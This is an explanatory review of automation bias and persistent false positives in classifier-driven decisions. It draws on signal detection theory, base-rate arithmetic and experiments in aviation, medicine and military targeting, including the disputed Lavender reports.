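# Automation bias and false-positive targets: why operators misjudge system classifications and how to handle persistent false positives

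## What are automation bias and false-positive targets?

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than its accuracy warrants, at the expense of other evidence. A false-positive target is an object or place that a system or database wrongly lists as a target, such as an airliner that appears on a radar display as an attacking jet. Both problems arise when a machine sorts what it senses into classes (hostile or friendly, faulty or sound, diseased or healthy) and an operator decides how to respond. Most of the research comes from defence, aviation, rail, medicine and process control. In nearly all of it the operator is a person, but an AI model can now fill that role.

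Suppose an operator is watching an air-defence display. The label on one track (the system's running record of a single moving object) changes from "unknown" to "hostile", and the operator has about a minute to decide whether to treat the object as an attacker. The operator can accept or dismiss the label, and the label can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Track is hostile (system right) | Track is harmless (system wrong) |
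|---|---|---|
| Operator accepts the label | Correct action against an attacker | Commission error: action against a false-positive target |
| Operator dismisses the label | Wrong dismissal: an attacker gets through | Correct dismissal of a false positive |

No single level of trust in the system prevents both errors. An operator who becomes more willing to overrule it will attack fewer harmless aircraft but also let more hostile ones through, unless the operator has other evidence to distinguish them.

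### Names for the errors

Kathleen Mosier, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, and her colleagues introduced the phrase "automation bias" in a study of pilots in a simulated flight, according to the review *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009). The psychologist Linda Skitka split the bias into two errors in *Automation*, a report to NASA on four years of work with Mosier. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong directive or warning without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. They make an omission error when they overlook a problem because the system raised no alert. Alberdi and colleagues give a radar example of an omission error, in which a tool highlights targets on the screen but leaves one out, and an experienced operator misses a target they might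 well have spotted without the tool.

Both definitions depend on other evidence. Skitka could count commission errors because she told participants that the automated aid might fail but their gauges never would. Anyone who followed the aid when the gauges contradicted it had weighed the evidence wrongly, whatever the reason. Real air-defence displays have no instrument that is guaranteed to be right, so it is much harder to say whether an operator who accepted a wrong label was biased or unlucky.

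The opposite failing is usually called disuse. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined disuse as the neglect or underuse of automation, in contrast to misuse, their term for overreliance on it. More recent writers often use the term algorithm aversion. Rejecting or ignoring a correct classification counts as disuse only when the system's output is accurate enough to deserve use.

Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished two responses that people usually lump together as "relying on" a machine. Compliance means acting as if there is a target when the system reports one. Reliance means neither acting nor checking when the system reports nothing. Alberdi and colleagues connect these responses to Skitka's two types of error, with undue compliance leading to commission errors and undue reliance to omission errors. The operator with the hostile track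 has to decide whether to comply, while the question of reliance arises whenever the system shows no alert.

A bad outcome does not by itself show bias. If a system is right 99 times in 100 and the operator has no better information, following it is sensible, even though this will end badly one time in 100. Alberdi and colleagues object to the terms "complacency" and "over-reliance" for a related reason. These words blame the operator, so designers prescribe more training when the cause may lie in the tool or in how people make decisions under uncertainty. Usage is still loose. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines the bias simply as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, and notes that a bias against the system can also do harm. Judging how much reliance is too much requires knowing how often the system is right and in which direction it errs.

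### How a detector turns evidence into an alert

Detectors make mistakes mainly because their evidence is ambiguous. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to occur with high fluid pressure in the eye. In their simplified figures, healthy eyes give readings from 0 to 40, and eyes with glaucoma give readings from 10 to 50. A reading of 5 can only come from a healthy eye and a reading of 45 only from an eye with glaucoma, but a reading of 25 can come from either. Wherever the cutoff for a diagnosis is set within this overlap, it will misclassify some eyes.

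Signal detection theory treats every yes-or-no detector in this way. Its standard graph, which plots hits against false alarms for each possible line, goes back to the Second World War, when analysts wanted to know how well radar distinguished enemy planes from random interference, as the same authors recount in *Better Decisions through Science* (2000). The theory names four results:

- a hit: the system alerts and the target is there;
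- a miss: the system stays silent and the target is there;
- a false alarm, or false positive: the system alerts and there is no target;
- a correct rejection: the system stays silent and there is no target.

These describe the system alone, before the operator has done anything. Two properties of the detector determine how common each one is. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how far apart the readings from targets and non-targets lie. Better sensors and better algorithms raise it. The threshold is the amount of evidence the system needs before it alerts, and the designer can move it at will. If H is the hit rate (the share of real targets that set off an alert) and F is the false-alarm rate (the share of non-targets that do), then

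d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve and c is the threshold. A c of zero is neutral, a negative c is lenient and a positive c is strict.

If an alert's sensitivity stays fixed, lowering its threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) built two versions of a cockpit alert that warned student pilots of aircraft on conflicting courses while they flew a simulated task. In each run 80 aircraft appeared, 46 of them in conflict. With a neutral threshold, the alert missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms. With a lower threshold, it missed 4 and gave 16. Sensitivity (d′) was similar in both versions, at about 1.3 with the neutral threshold and 1.4 with the lower one.

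The same scale can measure the operator. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, had students search blurred grids of digits for a 3, first with no help and then with a red or green cue before each image. The students had different thresholds, meaning some needed more convincing than others before they clicked "threat". Wiczorek and colleagues defined compliance as how far a person's threshold dropped after a red cue, compared with no cue, and reliance as how far it rose after a green one. A score of zero means the cue made no difference. The method usefully compares people with their own unaided judgment, so someone who would have said "threat" anyway does not count as compliant.

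### Why designers set thresholds low

Wickens and Colcombe note that designers of safety systems usually choose a lenient threshold because they assume that a miss does more harm than a false alarm. For example, a missed attacker can sink a ship, while a false alert takes some of the crew's attention.

A correctly set up system can produce alerts that are usually wrong, because a miss can be much worse than a false alarm. If a miss is k times as bad, total expected harm is lowest when the system alerts at every probability above 1/(1 + k). When a miss is 20 times as bad, the system should alert whenever the chance of a real target exceeds about 5%. Swets and colleagues use the same figure for breast cancer, where a 5% probability may justify more imaging or a biopsy. In their illustration, a 5% threshold finds 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of every 100 healthy women, while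 a 2% threshold finds 95 and wrongly flags 50.

This calculation weighs the harm of an alert, which is small if the alert only prompts a closer look. Firing at an airliner does far more harm, so a threshold suited to deciding what to inspect is not suited to deciding what to shoot. An operator who treats an alert as grounds to fire is relying on a trade-off that nobody made for that purpose. Something similar happened with early HIV tests. Laboratories set the thresholds to screen donated blood, where a false positive wastes a pint of blood. Swets and colleagues found the same thresholds being used to test people, where a false positive frightens a patient.

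Often no one calculates where to set the threshold. Swets and colleagues reported in 2000 that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate without mentioning the false-alarm rate, and that manufacturers were willing to comply. A manufacturer can meet that requirement alone by lowering the threshold, without improving the sensor.

### Rare targets and the meaning of an alert

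The value of an alert also depends on the base rate, which is how common real targets are among everything the system examines. Suppose the air-defence system examines 10,000 tracks, of which 20 are hostile, with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. Its d′ is about 3.7, far higher than the cockpit alert's, and its threshold is slightly stricter than neutral.

Of the 20 hostile tracks it flags 19. Of the 9,980 harmless ones it flags 2%, or about 200. The operator therefore sees some 219 "hostile" labels, of which 19 are true. The share of alerts that are true is the positive predictive value, or PPV, and here it is about 9%. In general, with p for the base rate,

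PPV = H·p / [H·p + F·(1 − p)]

The detector stays the same in every row of the next table. Only the number of hostile tracks changes.

| Hostile tracks in 10,000 | True alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 200 | 9% |
| 200 | 190 | 196 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |

In a trial where half the tracks are hostile, the system's alerts would thus nearly always be right, but over a peaceful sea, ten out of eleven alerts from the same system would be wrong. This affects research too. Half the images in the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues contained a target, and more than half the aircraft in Wickens and Colcombe's were in conflict. Participants in such studies form their trust or distrust of a system while seeing far more true alerts than most operators see at work.

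People use "false-alarm rate" for both the share of harmless tracks that trigger an alert (2% in the example) and the share of alerts that are false (91%). A supplier can quote the first figure in good faith to a customer who takes it to mean the second.

The same arithmetic applies to real systems. Wickens and Colcombe cite air traffic control systems in which well over half of the conflict alarms may be false. Swets and colleagues report that aviation officials asked whether one true alarm in 20 would be enough to keep pilots responding quickly. Their most extreme case is a detector that the US Federal Aviation Administration considered for finding plastic explosives in luggage. With a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would produce an estimated 5 million false positives for each true positive. Those figures imply roughly one bomb in 95 million bags.

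Distrusting an alert can therefore be reasonable. An operator who dismissed every "hostile" label in the example would be right 91% of the time, but would also let all 20 attackers through. The label is still informative, because it raises the chance that a track is hostile from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 12. Whether that is high enough depends on the action. At a PPV of 9%, firing on the label alone makes sense only if letting an attacker through is more than about ten times as bad as shooting at a harmless aircraft. Taking 20 seconds to check a second source of evidence makes sense on almost any view of how bad each error is.

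If the readings follow normal curves of equal width, a stricter threshold that cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would reduce the false alerts from 200 to 20 and raise the PPV to about 44%, but it would also increase the number of missed attackers from one to four. Few commanders would accept those extra misses lightly. But the lenient threshold can also lead to missed attackers, because after many false alarms people respond to alerts more slowly or less often (the cry-wolf effect). Parasuraman and Riley attributed much disuse of automation to false alarms, which they said are often so numerous because whoever set the threshold ignored the base rate.

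### Where a false positive comes from

The 200 false alerts may have different causes, although the calculation so far treats them as interchangeable. The cause of a false positive determines whether it will recur.

Some false positives happen by chance. Sea clutter, a weak return or electrical noise pushes a harmless track's reading just over the threshold, and on the next sweep the reading falls back. If the noise is independent from one sweep to the next, a harmless track that has triggered one alert has only a 2% chance of triggering another. About 4 of the 200 harmless tracks would do so, compared with about 18 of the 19 hostile ones, so a second alert would be strong evidence that a track is hostile.

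Other false positives come from a systematic fault in the sensor or classifier, where some feature of the object or its surroundings leads the system to the wrong class every time. For example, a transponder may transmit the wrong code, or the developers may never have included a type of aircraft in their data. Antibody tests for HIV can fail in this way because the antibodies sometimes have causes other than the virus. Swets and colleagues explain that laboratories follow a positive result with a different, more sophisticated test. Repeating the first test would only find the same antibodies. A false-alarm rate of 2% can mean that every harmless track has a 2% chance of a wrong label, or that the same 2% of harmless tracks get the wrong label every time. The PPV is the same in both cases, but in the second, another alert from the same system adds no evidence, even if it feels like confirmation.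 Kahn and colleagues describe a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office that led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, as users kept accepting its errors despite substantial evidence against them.

A false positive can also come from a stale or wrong record, even without a detection error. For example, a database may still list a building as a barracks after the army has moved out and a clinic has moved in. A camera pointed at the coordinates will show a building where the record places it. This match may reassure the operator, but it confirms only the building's location, not who is inside. Neither a sharper sensor nor a stricter threshold removes this kind of false-positive target. Like a systematic fault, it produces a persistent false positive, which recurs for the same object, place or condition until somebody fixes the cause, in this case by correcting the entry.

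## Why do operators accept a classification that is wrong?

A false positive does most of its harm when an operator acts on it, sometimes with better evidence in plain view. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) investigated whether an automated aid itself makes this error more likely. People performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA gives detailed figures for an experiment of the same design, almost certainly the same one.

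### The simulated flights

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. Their main task was to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to watch a map and four gauges, and press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge went into its red zone. There were 100 of these events.

Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. It stayed silent on six, and on the other six it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted.

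| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong directive | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

On average, students with the aid caught 59% of the six events it didn't announce, while students without the aid caught 97%. The aided students also followed an average of 65% of the aid's six wrong directives. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

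Later summaries report these numbers differently, perhaps partly because the discussion in Skitka's report gives the 59% as 65%. The totals confirm the 59%. Aided students averaged 88.67 correct responses, 83.03 of them on events that the aid handled correctly, which leaves 5.64 for the 12 failures. This equals the 3.56 unannounced events they caught plus the 2.08 wrong directives they resisted. The 65% is probably the commission error rate, printed in the wrong place.

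The aided students did better than the unaided students over the whole session, although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the disparity as cause for alarm about modern cockpits. Their accuracy was about 13 percentage points higher on events where the aid was right and about 52 points lower where it failed. If they had behaved the same way at other failure rates, the aid would have stopped helping once it failed on about one event in five. This calculation weights all events equally, which is reasonable for button presses but not for missile launches.

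Trained pilots make the same kind of error. In Mosier's 1992 study of a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, and three quarters of them complied (described in Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026, *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*). A quarter of the pilots using a traditional checklist made the same mistake, so only the difference between the two groups can be attributed to the automation.

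### Shortcuts, attention, responsibility and workload

The students in Skitka's study followed wrong directives from the aid even though they thought it could make mistakes. On average they estimated its reliability at about 82%, below the actual 94%, and all of them remembered being told that the instruments were always right.

Mosier and her colleagues explained such behaviour in 1998 as a mental shortcut. Reading one line of text takes less effort than checking four gauges and a map, and it usually gives the same answer, so people rely on the text and skip the check. On this account, the wish to save effort is enough to produce a commission error, even in someone with no special faith in computers.

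Other researchers blame overtrust, meaning more trust than the system's performance warrants. Jovchevski and his co-authors cite a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which players decided whether to cooperate with a partner after studying that partner's past choices. Among players who had judged their partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when they received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. These players had already formed their own view, so saving effort does not explain well why they changed their minds.

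The two accounts may apply in different conditions. Jovchevski and colleagues note that in Skitka's early work, participants who believed computers were superior were much more likely to follow recommendations that contradicted the evidence in front of them. When participants had to look for the evidence, such beliefs mattered less and vigilance more.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained these errors mainly in terms of attention. An operator with several tasks tends to pay less attention to the raw data behind an automated function, because the function usually needs no help. The operator may then never look at a reading that contradicts the automation, or may look at it without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey also allowed that people may notice the reading but give it too little weight, though they found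 little evidence on how often this happens.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, David Lyell and colleagues (2017) gave 120 final-year medical students a simulated system that warned of unsafe prescriptions. When the warnings were wrong, students made commission errors at rates of 52% to 66%, depending on the condition. Correct warnings sharply reduced prescribing errors. People with such a system spend less of their time viewing drug references than people without one, and those who view them less make more errors. This fits the attentional account, although people who rarely open the references may also be less careful in other ways.

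Operators may also feel that an automated aid relieves them of responsibility for monitoring. After the flights, Skitka asked the aided students whether the aid had let them offload responsibility. Those who agreed more strongly had followed more wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more unannounced events (0.44). Because they answered after the flights, some students may have been explaining their errors rather than reporting what caused them.

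In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka compared 48 people flying alone with 48 pairs. The co-pilots had to help watch for events while doing multiplication problems. Pairs made neither more nor fewer errors than individuals. Across all crews, participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong directives. If two people had missed events independently at that rate, a pair would have missed only about 0.6 of the six. A second person watching the same aid evidently adds much less protection than an independent check would.

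The role of workload is less clear. Skitka's students with the aid found the session as demanding as those without it and did no better at the joystick task, so the aid did not noticeably free them to do other things. Human-factors researchers had generally thought that automation bias appears only when people do several tasks at once. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies and found it in single tasks too. In the prescribing experiment, neither interruptions nor more complex cases changed the error rates.

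### Why reliable aids have hard-to-catch errors

Lyell and Coiera found that the single tasks in which the bias appeared usually involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and that the aid's output was hard to verify. An operator can confirm at a glance that a gauge is in the red, but confirming that a scan shows cancer can mean rereading the whole scan, in which case the aid saves no work. They concluded that the bias seems to depend on how mentally demanding a decision is. They warned that few of the 40 studies had reported whether people using an aid made significantly more errors than a control group, so this conclusion needs better evidence.

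The difficulty of checking matters more as a system improves. Suppose the system is right with probability r, a check costs c in time and effort, and acting on an undetected error costs L. If a check always reveals the truth, it is worth making when

(1 − r) · L > c

As a system's reliability rises from 90% to 99%, the share of checks that find an error falls from one in ten to one in a hundred. An operator who has made dozens of checks without finding an error has good reason to expect the next one to find nothing, and will be inclined to skip it. Skipping it may even be sensible if errors do little harm. But if acting on an error is 1,000 times worse than making a check, checking remains worthwhile until the system is right 99.9% of the time, and few people can stay alert through a thousand checks to find one error.

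If operators check a system less carefully as it improves, they can cancel out the improvement. The share of classifications that are both wrong and uncaught is (1 − r)(1 − v), where r is the share that the system gets right and v is the share of its errors that operators catch. This comes to 2% for a system that is right 90% of the time with operators who catch 80% of its errors, and also for a system that is right 98% of the time with operators who catch none. Operators also lose skills that they seldom use, so those who rarely check may do it badly when they need to.

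### AI aids in medicine

AI aids increasingly do this kind of hard-to-verify diagnostic work. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI model's estimate beside them. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The estimates came from a real detection model, which was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

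The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown. To count cases of automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues used a 25% tumour-cell threshold that matters for genetic testing, and treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side as the true value. Experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold in 67 of the 560 aided judgments. The switch corrected an error in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one in 38. The study's automation bias rate is those 38 cases as a share of all aided judgments, or 7%.

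Time pressure did not make these harmful switches more common, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it. But in those cases, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. In the researchers' statistical model, the weight experts gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure, while the weight they gave their own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. More experienced experts relied on the AI somewhat less.

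The 7% is a share of all aided judgments, including those where the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start, so it understates how often experts who were initially right followed the AI when it was wrong. It may also include changes the AI didn't cause, because experts who re-estimate an image after two weeks will sometimes cross the threshold anyway. Measuring how often would have required a third round without the AI.

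*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial carried out in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

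Doctors who received sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). Their leading diagnoses were correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

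Because the doctors were randomly assigned, the bad advice clearly caused the lower scores. But every doctor in the comparison group had access to good advice, which raises scores. Part of the gap may come from help that the doctors given bad advice did not get, rather than from errors they would have avoided on their own. Separating the two would require a third group with no AI.

Rosbach and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which wrong computer advice raised the risk of a wrong clinical decision by 26% compared with no advice. They credit the figure to Lyell and Coiera, but the blog Ethical Psychology (2026) credits it to a different review, which covered 74 studies. The 26% is a relative increase, so it would raise an error rate of 20% to about 25%.

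Operators may feel more confident even when an aid misleads them. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work less taxing, even when they had changed a right answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases.

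### The dispute over Lavender

Commentators often cite Lavender, an Israeli military system, as a case of automation bias in war. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the system had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Unnamed intelligence officers told him they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm the target was a man. They also said the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found about 10% to be wrong, and approved the system for wide use.

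The Israel Defense Forces disputed this account in a statement to the Guardian. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The 20-second and 10% figures in Abraham's article both come from anonymous officers' testimony, so the extent of human review remains in dispute.

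If that testimony is accurate, an analyst with 20 seconds has no real chance to find out whether a name is wrong. If commanders knew that about one name in ten was wrong and still ordered strikes, they had decided how many mistaken attacks they would accept. An analyst who approved all of 1,000 names, about 100 of them wrong, would be carrying out the policy as intended. Jovchevski and colleagues therefore argue that such killings would be a wrongful or malicious use of the system rather than a product of automation bias.

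The term "automation bias" would fit better if the military's account is right. Analysts who had the time, the evidence and a duty to examine each target independently, and who still approved wrong names, may well have relied too heavily on the system. Commanders can also be biased, for example if they assume that an error rate from one sample holds for every later list. Deciding between these explanations would require records of what each analyst could see, how much time they had, and what their orders were.

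### When is an error automation bias?

The Lavender dispute illustrates a general objection to the concept of automation bias. An investigator can apply the label to any accident in which a person went along with a machine that was wrong, but the label may only restate what happened without explaining why the person went along.

Jovchevski and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which the operator must have had practical access to evidence against the system's output. This means that someone with the expertise the job requires, making a proper effort, could have recognised the conflict at the time. A reading five menus deep does not count if the operator had only ten seconds. They call it weak automation bias when the operator never looks at such evidence, and strong when the operator considers it and follows the system anyway.

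They offer the pathology study as an example of strong bias, but it does not quite fit, because the experts had made their first judgments two weeks before they looked at the images again and saw the AI's estimate. Some may never have formed the correct judgment a second time, and so had no correct judgment to overrule.

Abandoning a correct judgment to follow an aid does not prove that an operator is biased. If an operator working alone is right 80% of the time and an aid is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, the aid is right in 69% of their disagreements on yes-or-no questions. An operator with no other information should therefore side with the aid, which raises the operator's accuracy from 80% to 90%. Doing so also overturns a correct first judgment in 8% of all cases, slightly more than the 7% that Rosbach and colleagues counted as automation bias. An investigator who looked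 only at those cases would conclude that the operator trusted the aid too much.

The remedy is to also count the switches that correct an error. The imaginary operator corrects an error in 18% of cases, more than twice as often as the aid causes one. The pathologists did worse, with 29 corrections and 38 new errors. This suggests that they gave the AI too much weight around the 25% threshold, but a difference of nine in 67 could easily be due to chance. On average, they gave it a weight of 0.44, close to the 0.5 that Rosbach and colleagues describe as generally rational for independent, well-intentioned advice.

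However, a good overall record does not always justify deference, because what matters is the system's accuracy on cases like the one at hand. Jovchevski and colleagues imagine a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant with an irregular income creditworthy, but a scoring system rates the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data include too few gig workers, yet follows it because it is usually right. They argue that this is bias because the officer has a specific reason to doubt the system about this applicant. The same reasoning applies to an air-defence operator who knows that the classifier was not trained on a certain type of aircraft.

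People may also follow a system they do not trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools could predict behaviour, but preferred to use them because this lowered their own professional risk. They also describe doctors who could face sanctions for prescribing more than a drug-monitoring system recommends. Such people may weigh the evidence correctly and still follow the system, because they would risk more by being wrong after rejecting its advice than after following it.

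## Why do operators dismiss a classification that is right?

Operators also make the opposite error, dismissing a correct classification or acting on it too late. The best-known explanation is the cry-wolf effect, in which a false alarm makes the system less credible and people take fewer precautions at the next warning. Researchers usually cite *Cry Wolf*, a 1983 book by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, for this idea. Delay can do as much harm as dismissal. An air-defence operator who has a minute to decide and spends 50 seconds doubting the label may have too little time left to act.

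### Matching responses to the alarm's record

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding manual task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to alarms at roughly the rate they expected them to be true, which is known as probability matching. The rest responded to all the alarms or to none.

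Matching does worse than a fixed rule if the operator cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 25 out of 100 alarms are true, an operator who matches will respond to 25 alarms, in effect at random, and only about six of those will be true.

| Policy | True alarms ignored | False alarms acted on | Total errors | Harm if a miss is 20 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every alarm | 25 | 0 | 25 | 500 |
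| Respond to 25% at random | 18.75 | 18.75 | 37.5 | 394 |
| Respond to every alarm | 0 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Every alarm here has the same 25% chance of being true, so if both errors are equally bad, it is better to ignore all 100. In general, when a share p of alarms is true, the better of always responding and always ignoring is right in max(p, 1 − p) of cases, while matching is right in p² + (1 − p)². With p at 75%, these are 75% and 62.5%. For the 100 alarms here, if ignoring a true alarm is 20 times as bad as responding to a false one, the best rule is to respond to every alarm, and matching does more than five times as much harm.

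A matched response rate doesn't prove that someone is guessing. An operator who judged every alarm correctly would also respond to exactly 25 of the 100. Responding now and then can also reveal that a system has improved, which someone who ignores every alarm may never discover. But people also match in settings without alarms. Ellerby and Tunney's *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task* describes matching as an extreme case of a general tendency to spread choices across options, even when this lowers the total reward.

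False alarms can also slow people down. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) cite an experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but slowly when only 25% were.

It is less clear how many false alarms it takes to change behaviour. Weibull, Lidestam and Prytz (2023), in *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, put 110 drivers in a simulator, where most of them received three warnings that an ambulance or police car was approaching. At the third warning, drivers who had received only true warnings took 14.2 seconds to move over once the vehicle was visible, while those who had received at least one false warning took 18.3 seconds. However, the drivers who received false warnings had also encountered fewer emergency vehicles, and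 drivers became faster with practice, even in a control group without warnings. At their first real encounter, drivers who had received two false warnings took 19.8 seconds, less than the 21.8 seconds for drivers who received only true warnings. Lack of practice could therefore explain much of the gap at the third warning.

### False alarms compared with misses

Lowering a threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so it matters which of them harms the operator's performance more. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge for failures. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. Students had to work out its value and decide whether it lay within a range that changed on every trial, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. After 20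 practice trials, they did 80 test trials of 30 seconds each, half of which contained a failure. After each trial, the screen flashed green or red to show whether they had been right.

One group worked without help, and the other three each had an aid that announced failures aloud. One aid was perfect, one gave many false alarms and one missed most failures. Both imperfect aids were right on 60% of trials, and students knew which kind of error their aid tended to make.

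| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid's hits / misses | – | 40 / 0 | 40 / 0 | 8 / 32 |
| Aid's false alarms / correct rejections | – | 0 / 40 | 32 / 8 | 0 / 40 |
| Students' sensitivity (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| True alarms that students accepted | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| False alarms that students accepted | – | – | 35% | – |
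| Seconds to respond to a failure the aid announced | 0.91 (unannounced) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

Students whose aid gave many false alarms detected failures less accurately than students with no aid. They were also less accurate than students with the miss-prone aid, who did not differ significantly from the unaided group. Each group had only eight students, and one student was later excluded, but the difference between the two imperfect aids was statistically significant.

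The cry-wolf effect appeared here as a delay in accepting true alarms. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid accepted 93% of them, but took four times as long as students with the perfect aid, probably because they read the gauge first. Their low d′ came mainly from accepting 35% of the false alarms. When the aid was silent, they wrongly reported a failure only 8% of the time. If they had also accepted only 8% of the false alarms, their d′ would have been about 2.9, close to the unaided score.

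### Why false alarms also damage reliance

Because the false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, students could safely have ignored the gauge until the aid gave an alert. They evidently checked it anyway, since their joystick error before any alert averaged 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the groups with a perfect aid or none. The miss-prone group averaged 182, which was not significantly different from 243.

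The simplest reading of Meyer's distinction is that false alarms should reduce only compliance and misses should reduce only reliance. Misses had the predicted effect. Students with the miss-prone aid did worse on the joystick task but responded to the aid's alarms as quickly as students with the perfect aid. False alarms, however, reduced both compliance and reliance.

Dixon and colleagues suggested three possible reasons. Frequent alerts may have been distracting, since this aid gave 72 and the perfect one only 40. False alarms are also more noticeable than misses, so students may have concluded that the aid was unreliable in general. Or they may have looked at the gauge early to be ready to judge the next alert. Dixon and colleagues noted that the students' decisions were slower, not faster, which seems to be evidence against the third explanation. But the aid gave an alert on nine trials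 out of ten, and anyone who expected to have to check the gauge within seconds had good reason to look early. In that case, students would have controlled the joystick poorly because they were preparing to check a doubtful alarm, not because they distrusted the aid when it gave no alert.

Wiczorek and colleagues ran an experiment in which students judged blurred grids of digits. Every image had a cue, and students learned after every answer whether they had been right, so wrong red cues were as easy to notice as wrong green ones. In two of the groups, 90% of green cues were correct. The group whose red cues were 95% correct relied on the green cues, but the group whose red cues were only 75% correct showed no measurable reliance on them. In contrast, changing the accuracy of the green cues from 75% to 95% had no significant effect on compliance with the red ones.

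This makes it hard to explain the asymmetry by how visible the errors are. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, so any doubt about a system makes them unwilling to trust an all-clear. The scoring gave participants no reason to fear misses more, since they lost 10 points for either kind of error.

The experiment also gives unusually clear evidence of disuse. The better cues had a d′ of 3.03, while students working alone scored about 1. With these cues, students reached 2.05 in one block of trials and 2.39 in a later one. They would have done better by ignoring the images and clicking whatever the cue indicated.

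### When false alarms do little damage

Other experiments make false alarms look much less harmful. Wickens and Colcombe found that pilots with a lower-threshold cockpit alert detected conflicts far more accurately than pilots with a neutral-threshold one (a d′ of 3.38 against 1.89). They also controlled the simulated aircraft better, although in some conditions they took about a second longer to respond. Around 70% of the lower-threshold alerts were true. The comparison was between two separate groups of 12 pilots, and Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large improvement. They warned against assuming the same benefit where well under half of alerts are true.

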